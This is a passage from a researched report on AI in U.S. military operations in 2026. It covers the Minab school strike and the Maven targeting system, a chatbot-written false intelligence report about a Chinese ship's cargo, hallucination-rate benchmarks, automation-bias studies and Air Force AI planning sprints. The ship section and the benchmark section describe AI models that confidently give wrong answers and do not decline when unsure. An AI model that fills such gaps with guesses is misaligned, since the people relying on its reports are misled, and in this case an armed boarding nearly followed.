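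The Pentagon has investigated the strike but kept its report secret, so outsiders depend on what officials have told journalists anonymously. Bloomberg reporters spoke to several officials directly involved in the investigation. Their article in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, describes a series of small failures rather than one disastrous decision.

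### A school listed as a naval base

Satellite images from 2013 show the school's building as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. By 2016, a fence separated it from the rest of the compound and the pupils had their own entrance, according to IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*, which retells a CNN investigation. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and was active on social media, Air Force Times notes. The Guards' naval base remained less than 100 yards away.

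American planners get basic facts about such places from the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. It supplies both the target lists and the no-strike lists, so a single wrong entry can put a protected building on the target list. The Government Accountability Office warned in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs. The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated database, MARS, but the work is years behind schedule.

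In 2019, an intelligence analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed that the Minab site had changed. The analyst wrote a remark about it in a digital tool that was not connected to MIDB, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg report. The analyst also told one other person. Over the following years, people reviewed the same building several more times, but none of them updated the entry.

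The unconnected tool was a technical barrier, like the incompatible radios in Vassiliou and Alberts's cases. But MIDB accepts manual updates, so somebody could presumably have phoned or written to the people who maintained it. Minab therefore also resembles the cases in which people didn't talk even though they could have.

The dates suggest that old satellite images, which journalists often blame, were only part of the problem. Targeting officials reportedly used images that nobody had updated for seven years, which would make them about as old as the analyst's remark. The fence and the playground were already there by then. If the seven-year figure is right, anyone who examined the images closely could have spotted the school, and the description in the database was even older than the images.

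Accounts also differ on what that description was. Most say the building was described as a Guards naval facility, but Newser, summarising a *Washington Post* report, says its category was "factory" and that officials may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. If so, that was a separate mistake, because an outdated naval label alone would not explain why a school was categorised as a factory.

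Nobody has explained publicly how the building first became a target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says the compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, suggests that planners had marked aim points across the whole compound, including this building, for an old war plan that then went unused. That is a guess, but it would explain how a school could be listed as part of a base without anyone choosing to attack a school.

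### What Maven did with the entry

The military calls the steps from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain". Intelligence analysts and imagery specialists describe a site, and planners known as targeteers match it with a weapon and an aim point. Lawyers then review the proposal, and a commander approves it before a crew launches. The Maven Smart System is now used after the first intelligence work and before the later reviews.

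Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, radar and reports from human informants. Staff can use it to plan a strike by clicking and dragging on a screen. The software can suggest targets and help staff rank them, choose munitions and estimate the fuel a strike needs. Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can ask for a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations, ranked by strategic importance.

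In late February, the administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guards' navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as a Guards facility, into Maven, which listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

Officials told Bloomberg that staff in earlier conflicts spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. The work includes judging how well each target serves the aims of the operation, which is separate from checking whether the building is still what the database describes. Software can judge a target's value to the operation quickly and correctly from a false entry. In this case, the false entry probably made the site look more valuable, since the planners wanted naval targets.

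It is unclear how much of the recommendation came from AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti adds that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on its lists. Under the investigators' account, a person may have selected the site and used Maven to process it, or the software may have drawn it from the stored list.

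### The checks that did not catch it

Before the war, analysts had little time to update information on thousands of sites. They started with mobile missile launchers and aircraft, which threatened American forces directly, and gave fixed sites lower priority. They had not finished when the attack began, and intelligence on many targets was more than ten years old.

This order of work had a reasonable basis, because a launcher can move overnight and a building can't. But a building's use can change, and analysts could have checked for that years earlier. Commanders could also have postponed attacks on fixed sites that nobody had checked. They would have given up some surprise, but it's hard to see what they would have lost by leaving this building until the second day.

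The databases contained warnings that the entries needed checking. CNN's sources said senior officers set these warnings aside to move quickly (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian summary of the same investigation, adds that the system required a senior officer's approval before a site with such a warning could go on the strike list. Two of CNN's sources said the decision to go ahead contributed directly to the strike on the school.

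CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why the staff expected this. If the staff assumed the data was sound because Maven showed no warning, they showed automation bias. But if the databases did show warnings that the data was old, the staff could not have been misled by a lack of warnings.

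Both accounts could be true of different people. Senior officers may have approved many old entries at once, and staff who handled the targets later may have seen them in Maven without any warning. The warnings may also have been too common to be useful. An alert that an entry is old does not identify which site has become a school, and officers who see the alert on hundreds of entries have little reason to stop at any of them. Only the investigation's records could show what each person saw on screen.

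After Central Command assembles a target list, its commander can order target vetting, in which officials look at new images and settle disagreements about what a site is. Although Pentagon doctrine makes this step optional, a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command did vet targets before the war, but whether it used this optional procedure is unclear, according to The Decoder. Albergotti also describes a human review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who noticed anything odd would normally have asked for software to compare old and new images, but without a recent image they had little reason to ask.

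The Pentagon had also cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to map where civilians lived and worked, estimate how many might be present, and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut several of these teams by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign.

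Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials told Bloomberg this was partly because so few people were left and partly because Central Command had decided not to involve them in planning. Such a review was never compulsory but had become routine. The officials did not know whether it would have raised doubts about the site. A specialist mapping the area from recent images might well have noticed a playground, but might have seen only a base if they had started from the same database entry.

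### How much checking 1,000 targets requires

A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Suppose each target needed two hours of fresh checking to find a recent image, compare it with an older one, search for public information and ask a colleague to confirm the result. Checking them all would take 2,000 staff hours, or about 83 people working without a break for a day. At five minutes per target, the work would take about 83 hours, which four people could finish in a day, but they would have time for little more than reading what was already on the screen.

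These figures show the size of the workload, not what happened in February. Much of the review took place before the first day, some of it years earlier. At eight hours a day, 2,000 hours of checking would take one person 250 working days, roughly a working year, or ten people 25 days.

Real updates have been slower than this. In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, American intelligence staff set out to update several thousand outdated targets there. They used new satellite images and other intelligence, and it took them more than a year. Before the Iran war the list was still growing, since officials reportedly added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*

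Trained people were scarce too. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, which produced the software, told Bloomberg that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, likewise argued that the fog of war could not explain the strike because planners had had months to choose their targets, according to Mehr News Agency's *نماینده همحزب ترامپ*, an Iranian report drawing on the Associated Press.

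Massie's argument is strong for a site that had been listed for years, but weaker for sites added in the final weeks, when checking each one properly would have meant attacking fewer places or starting later. Faster software made the list easier to build but did not increase the number of people who could check it.

### Software or people

Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information. But they said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

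Albergotti's sources also blamed people, saying that analysts missed a subtle change in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to put it into the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than human staff, and that even an internet search might have prevented the strike. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. Officials also told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause.

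The evidence supports this view of how the mistake began. The entry was wrong years before the United States used Maven in its attack on Iran, and a person had spotted the problem without AI. But the view explains less about why the mistake survived until 28 February. Albergotti wrote in March, before the investigator had submitted a report, and officials who later spoke to Bloomberg named excessive reliance on AI as one of several causes. Albergotti's claim about what AI could have found also concerns a search that apparently nobody asked it to run.

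Both sides have an interest in who is blamed. Palantir has contracts to protect, and military officials may prefer to blame a product or old data rather than a commander. But their accounts overlap more than it appears from the headlines. In both, people made the false entry, Maven quickly added it to a list of recommendations, and some staff assumed that the software had checked something it had not.

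The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran held the United States as a whole responsible. It found that the country had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike and another at Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were indiscriminate attacks and therefore war crimes. Its 18-page report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

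A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. She did not address the finding about verification. That finding would hold whether the commander received the false entry through Maven or on paper, because the attacker has the duty to check it.

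### The unreleased investigation

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. Within a week, the military had finished the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which ask whether a strike hit its target and what it destroyed. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts study all the available images and intelligence, according to Cohen in the CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

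An Air Force general from outside Central Command led a separate investigation and submitted a report in April, which Central Command kept. An American official told CNN that this investigation replaced the third stage and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years. Another CNN source disagreed, saying both reviews could have run at once. That source also said senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025, when CNN reported on an assessment that contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

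The secrecy also affected the war. Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with people involved in the strike, while commanders were still choosing targets in Iran from the same databases. Anyone else had to learn about the unconnected tool and the misplaced trust in Maven from the newspapers.

In July, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded the complete, unredacted investigation and a plan to prevent another such strike. Their letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) said the strike would be the American military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991 if the reported toll was correct. Trump told Fox News that month that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. The Pentagon had apparently not published the investigation by early December 2026.

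### What the changes to Maven would catch

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. In June, the Pentagon also announced a project using AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps will alert people to errors.

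A check of this kind could well have caught the Minab error. The school was visible in satellite images, on its own website and in business listings, all of which conflicted with the entry in MIDB. Connecting the analyst's tool to the database would have provided a fourth warning. But the software must compare the target list with sources other than MIDB, because the list came from MIDB and will match it even if the entry is wrong.

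It would be less help with a school that has no website, or with a military building whose owners recently let families move in but left its appearance unchanged. Public maps can also be wrong, and an opponent could label a missile store as a school, so a person still has to investigate each flag.

An invented example shows what could happen if staff start to rely on the new software check. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have a dangerously wrong entry, and hurried staff find five of them. The software finds eight, leaving two. If staff still check every target, and their mistakes are independent of the software's, they will find one of those two. If they check only the targets the software flags, both will get through. That is still better than missing five, but careful staff who could find nine of the ten alone would do worse by relying on the software.

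If the software also wrongly flags one in ten of the 990 sound entries, the staff will have 107 flags to investigate, only eight of which will mark real errors. Investigating them at two hours each would take 214 hours, about a tenth of the time needed to check every target. Nine people could finish in 24 hours if they worked without a break. But under pressure to produce targets, their commanders might treat the flags as they reportedly treated the database warnings in February.

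Central Command's staff expected Maven to find bad data when, according to Palantir, that was not the company's job. The software now does look for bad data, so staff have more reason to trust it when it flags nothing. How much more depends on which sources it searched for a particular target and how recent they were, and staff would need to see both before treating an unflagged target as checked.

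## A false AI-assisted report and the Chinese ship, 2026

A person had written the database entry behind the Minab strike years earlier. In the spring of 2026, during the same war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a new false claim from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report had circulated across the military with the false claim that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

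An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces, had written the report. Ynetnews, which retells CNN's account in detail, says the information about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst entered it into a chatbot, which combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

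Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo, and they called the operation off.

### What four people told CNN

This account depends on four anonymous sources, who may not all have described the same things. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four people said the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Ynetnews attributes the boarding preparations to all four. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's opinion.

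CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that the Pentagon had promoted GenAI.mil, its website for using commercial AI models, partly as a way to format documents, but nobody has said that the analyst used it. Nobody has explained why officials rechecked the report, either. They might have asked to see the manifest, called the analyst or found the claim implausible. The answer matters because a routine check would probably catch the next error too, while one officer's hunch might not.

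The retellings also disagree about who combined the sources. Most say the chatbot did, but in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave it both the secret and the public material. An analyst who had chosen the material would at least have known what the answer was based on, whereas if the chatbot had fetched it from a database, the analyst might never have read the intercepted signals.

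Many news organisations repeated the story, but their accounts all go back to the same four people, much as NORAD's confirmation of American 11 in 2001 went back to the FAA. Some details also changed. The headline of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* described components of a weapons programme as "nuclear arms on board".

### Official responses

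The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command did not immediately answer AFP's, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Defense Department official later neither confirmed nor denied the incident, telling the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations and is committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

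Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for inspectors general to investigate the ship incident and the Minab strike, and to look for other serious AI targeting failures that the military had not disclosed. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their letter, in which they attribute the false report to the Pacific branch, although in the press accounts that branch only supplied the information about the manifest. The senators were relying on public reporting, so their letter does not independently confirm it.

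Officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. The Government Accountability Office found related weaknesses in October, when it surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The auditors did not examine the ship incident.

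### What the standard format suggested

American intelligence agencies adopted common standards for analysis after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* explains that the methods behind these standards encourage analysts to show their work, guard against their biases and be open about uncertainty. Assessments also go through several layers of review, as a former CIA analyst describes in Homeland Security News Wire's *What They Want to Hear*. Officers who read such reports every day have good reason to associate the format with careful analysis and review.

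Formatting an intelligence report is the easy part. A former reviewer of the president's daily intelligence briefing, who now teaches students to write such reports, says they quickly learn that the hard part is "defensible sourcing" and separating evidence from inference (The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*). AI can supply the layout and professional tone without either. Nobody has published which reviews the ship report went through, but any that took place failed to catch the error before aircraft took off.

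When AI makes it easy to write a finished-looking report, a finished look can become weaker evidence that the report was checked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 per cent of properly checked reports are wrong, compared with 20 per cent of unchecked ones. If 5 reports in 100 are unchecked, readers can expect about 3 wrong reports (95 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.9). If AI raises the number of unchecked reports to 40 in 100, they can expect about 9 (60 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.2 = 9.2). The reports would look the same as before, so readers would have no obvious reason to trust them less.

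The record of where the report's claims came from could also have been lost in stages. For example, a manifest might list 40 vacuum pumps, which factories use to package food but which can also help to enrich uranium. An intercepted call might mention a buyer whose name resembles that of the company receiving the pumps. A chatbot given both might answer that the ship is carrying equipment for a uranium enrichment programme. The manifest documents the pumps, but the buyer's identity would depend on two similar names and the purpose would be the chatbot's guess, and the answer would combine all of this in one sentence.

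The analyst gives that sentence to a formatting tool. The tool has no record of which parts are guesses, so it writes the whole sentence as a key judgement and lists signals intelligence and open sources as the basis. An officer at another headquarters could easily conclude that two independent sources agree, which is the kind of cross-check that exposed NORAD's false alarms. But neither source mentioned enrichment. The officer may not be cleared to read the intercept, and would then have to ask someone who is.

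### How often models guess

The analyst's chatbot is unidentified, so no published test can show how likely it was to make this mistake. Tests of commercial models are still relevant, because a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of saying it does not know, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly.

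| Model | Month of result, 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 59% |

The firm introduced a new version of the test during the autumn, so small differences between September and the later months may mean little. But the gap between 4 and 59 per cent is much too large to dismiss as an effect of the new version.

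Much of the variation probably comes from what developers reward. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that grading correct answers without penalising wrong ones encourages models to attempt every question. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of guessing correctly, and that a right answer scores one point and declining scores zero. If a wrong answer also scores zero, guessing gains 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing loses 0.8 points on average, and the model does better to decline.

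Developers can therefore change the rate without making a model more knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut its rate from 92 to 51 per cent without reducing accuracy. Google cut its rate by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro (The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). The lowest rate on one of Artificial Analysis' 2026 leaderboards was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that can hold little knowledge but almost always declined to answer when it lacked the answer (Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*).

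A model with a lower hallucination rate can still be wrong just as often when it answers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives scores from November 2025. Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53 correctly and about 41 wrongly, and declined about 6. Claude 4.1 Opus had a much lower hallucination rate, and its scores imply about 36 correct answers, 31 wrong ones and 33 refusals. When the models did answer, Gemini was wrong 44 per cent of the time and Claude 46 per cent. Claude's advantage was that it gave fewer wrong answers in total and declined a third of the questions, so an analyst could then have looked for those answers elsewhere.

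The test measures what models recall, while the analyst gave the chatbot material to interpret. A model can improve at recall without improving at interpretation. In The Decoder's own fact-checking trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements it received, fewer than its predecessor, although its hallucination rate had fallen sharply.

### Why people accept the answer

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how experience with AI affects people's trust in it, using a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser sounded.

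People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Whether people changed their answers also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in themselves and how the adviser was described.

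The Pentagon wants to give AI to some three million people, many of whom will pass through that stage of slight knowledge. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts who are used to these tools may trust them too readily. The survey supports that worry only in part, because it suggests that people with extensive experience are less at risk than beginners. Its participants were also members of the public answering questions about pictures, with no colleagues to consult and no consequences for being wrong. Because they already differed in their experience with AI before the survey, other differences between them may explain some of the pattern.

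*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, reports three experiments with an actual chatbot and 1,372 participants in total. People solved short reasoning puzzles designed to tempt them into a wrong answer, and could ask the chatbot for help. Hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

In the first experiment, which had no time limit, access to a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with people working alone, while access to a wrong one lowered it by 15 points. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

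The second experiment added a time limit, which made people working alone less accurate. A correct chatbot made up for some of that loss, but a wrong one still reduced accuracy. The third experiment offered people money for correct answers and told them how they had done. This helped, but wrong chatbot answers still lowered accuracy. Haste therefore cannot fully explain why people accept wrong answers, and analysts given more time would not necessarily check them.

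These figures also help explain why relying on a chatbot can seem sensible. If the gains and losses from the first experiment held generally, a chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time, since 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. Most users would find that it helped. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and a mistake about a nuclear cargo can send a boarding party to a Chinese ship. The puzzles also differ from intelligence work because participants could have found the right answer by thinking harder, whereas the analyst may have needed to check other documents or ask someone who knew the cargo.

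Professional training does not reliably solve the problem. For *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. When the automated system falsely warned of an engine fire, the pilots shut down the engine even though other instruments showed it was running normally. The sample was small, and a fire warning demands a quicker response than a cargo manifest does.

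The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says companies adopting AI stress the common view that responsibility stays with whoever delivers the work. In the experiment with pilots, telling them that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A rule making analysts responsible for AI's mistakes would settle whom to blame but might do little to prevent them.

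### Mistakes that analysts made without AI

Analysts misled commanders long before chatbots existed. The American assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion was wrong, even though it had far more time and many more reviewers than the ship report seems to have had. In a closer precedent, American officials in 1993 accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks. Inspectors then searched its cargo in a Saudi port, with American experts present, and found none of the chemicals.

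The *Yinhe* incident shows that false intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo can arise without AI and be resolved without war. The two governments had time to negotiate an inspection then, but in 2026, according to CNN's sources, armed Americans were getting ready to board. The "almost started a war" remark is true only if China would have responded with force, which is impossible to know.

No public figures compare how often analysts make such errors with and without AI, so the ship incident can't show that AI has made intelligence less accurate overall. The error became public because people caught it and talked to reporters. One of CNN's sources said it was not the only hallucination of its kind, but gave no number. AI might also have prevented mistakes that nobody has reported, for instance by finding a document that contradicted an analyst's theory.

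AI clearly reduces the work needed to produce a bad report. A careless analyst once had to read the material, form a theory and write several pages in the expected style. The analyst could notice gaps in the evidence along the way, and clumsy writing might warn a reader. The analyst in this case seems to have used software for both the interpretation and the writing. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Intelligence officials also said AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute reports quickly, which would leave less time to check them.

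Rare errors matter more when a system has many users. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. If only one prompt in a million led to a false claim in a formal report, 30 million prompts would produce 30 such reports. Analysts in different commands may also ask the same model about the same ship, get the same wrong answer, and appear to confirm one another.

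## Experiments with AI as a military planner

The analyst who reported on the Chinese ship used a chatbot to interpret evidence. A military staff also has to work out how its commander could respond, and since 2025 the U.S. Air Force and Army have tested whether AI can help with that. In the best-known result, one company's software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were workable. Military personnel took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were workable.

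### From a mission to a plan

Suppose a division orders the invented brigade to keep the enemy off the near bank for three days and leave the bridge standing. The staff starts with mission analysis, which means defining the problem before anyone proposes a solution. They list the tasks the order states and those it only implies, such as moving civilians off the road. They note the limits on what the brigade may do and what the commander still needs to find out. They also separate facts from assumptions, for example the assumption that the river is too deep to ford.

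The staff then drafts several courses of action, such as blocking the bridge with one company or defending from the hills behind it. Each sets out which units do what, when, and with what support. Next, the staff tests each one in a war game. One officer moves the brigade's units, another replies as the enemy, and the first responds. If the enemy player finds a ford upstream, the brigade's reserve has to move, and the staff may discover that the reserve's fuel is in the wrong place.

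An early mistake can go unnoticed through all of this. If the staff has wrongly recorded as a fact that the river is too deep to cross, the officer playing the enemy may never look for a ford.

### The DASH sprints

The Air Force calls its experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Teams of programmers, mostly from private companies, spend about two weeks building software for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft during a fight. A squadron from Nellis Air Force Base ran the 2025 sprints in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Each sprint tested one task, and a larger experiment called MASH then combined the three tasks.

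| Experiment | Participants | Task for the software | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | 5 software teams; U.S. and Canadian battle managers | List possible and permissible actions towards a target or other object | Decisions 7 times faster with software | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 7 software teams; U.S. battle managers | Rank the weapons available for a target | 10 options in about 8 seconds; people took 16 minutes for 3 | Accuracy on par with people's; about 70% valid for one company |
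| DASH 3, September 2025 | 7 software teams; U.S., Canadian and British personnel | Build complete courses of action | Under a minute; people took about 19 minutes | 97% workable for the best tool; 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | 7 software teams; U.S. Air Force and Space Force personnel | Do all three tasks in sequence | 5 or 6 assignments in the time one had taken | No figure given |
| DASH, July 2026 | Company programmers; a mixed crew under a Space Force officer | Help with ambiguous problems while the rules of engagement changed | No figure given | No figure given |

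Most of these figures come from official articles by Deb Henley, of the Air Force's public affairs staff. DASH 1 measured the gain by having battle managers work through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Practice on the first scenario may account for some of the improvement.

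In DASH 2, the battle managers received a ranked list of weapons for each target, often with reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody could read 300 options during a battle, so the order of the list matters much more than its length. A single correction would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90.

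Estimates of the software's speed vary widely. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the figures in the table, which imply that the software was 120 times as fast at finishing a set of options and 400 times as fast per option. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, told DefenseScoop it was 16 times as fast. The two officers may have been referring to different parts of the work.

Claude also warned that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. This is consistent with the official finding that the software was as accurate as people, whose plans also had errors. But a battle manager who receives ten plans in eight seconds has to look for many more errors, in plans they did not make.

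### Ninety-seven per cent against 48

Both percentages come from DASH 3. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the best tool scored 97 per cent but gives no scores for the other six teams, so the comparison is between the best of seven tools and typical human performance. The Air Force did not name the company that built the best tool. Henley also does not say how many plans the evaluators scored, so 48 per cent could mean 12 out of 25 or 480 out of 1,000.

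Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the human planners problems outside their normal training and put them under pressure. Most of the planners knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the software received the same background material, about 20 pages long, but the people forgot or misremembered parts of it.

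The company behind the best tool had also prepared the material by putting all the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into something the software could use. People therefore did part of the software's work before the timing began.

The result still has some value, because a real crisis would also give tired people unfamiliar problems, and software that stores every missile's range would help them. But the test is weak evidence of how specialists would have done with systems they knew. It also compared people with software, whereas the Air Force wants them to work together. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point.

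"Viable" had a limited meaning too. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, a plan was viable if it could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. A plan that sent the last tanker aircraft to support an attack on an unimportant radar could pass that test and still be foolish. To judge whether it was, evaluators would need to know what else the commander might want the tankers for.

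The time people spend checking plans also affects how much the software helps. If 19 minutes was the time for one plan, people needed about 40 minutes for each workable plan (19 ÷ 0.48), while the best software needed about one (1 ÷ 0.97). If someone also spent five minutes checking every plan, whoever wrote it, people would need 50 minutes per workable plan and the software about six, so the software's advantage would fall from nearly 40-fold to about eightfold. That would still be a large improvement, but it depends on people spending those five minutes.

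Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Errors can build up when software does several steps in a row. If each of MASH's three tasks went right 90 per cent of the time, and errors were independent, all three would go right 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team completed five or six assignments in the time one had previously taken, but does not report what share of the plans were workable. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

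### Planning from messy data

*Beyond Targeting*, a CSET brief by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), looks at two kinds of planning that AI could speed up. The first is supplying artillery with ammunition. Faster targeting means that guns run out sooner, and planners then have to match stocks, trucks and routes with the units that need them most. The second is the 72-hour cycle that produces each day's air missions, in which staff choose targets, match them with weapons, assign aircraft and crews, and send out the orders.

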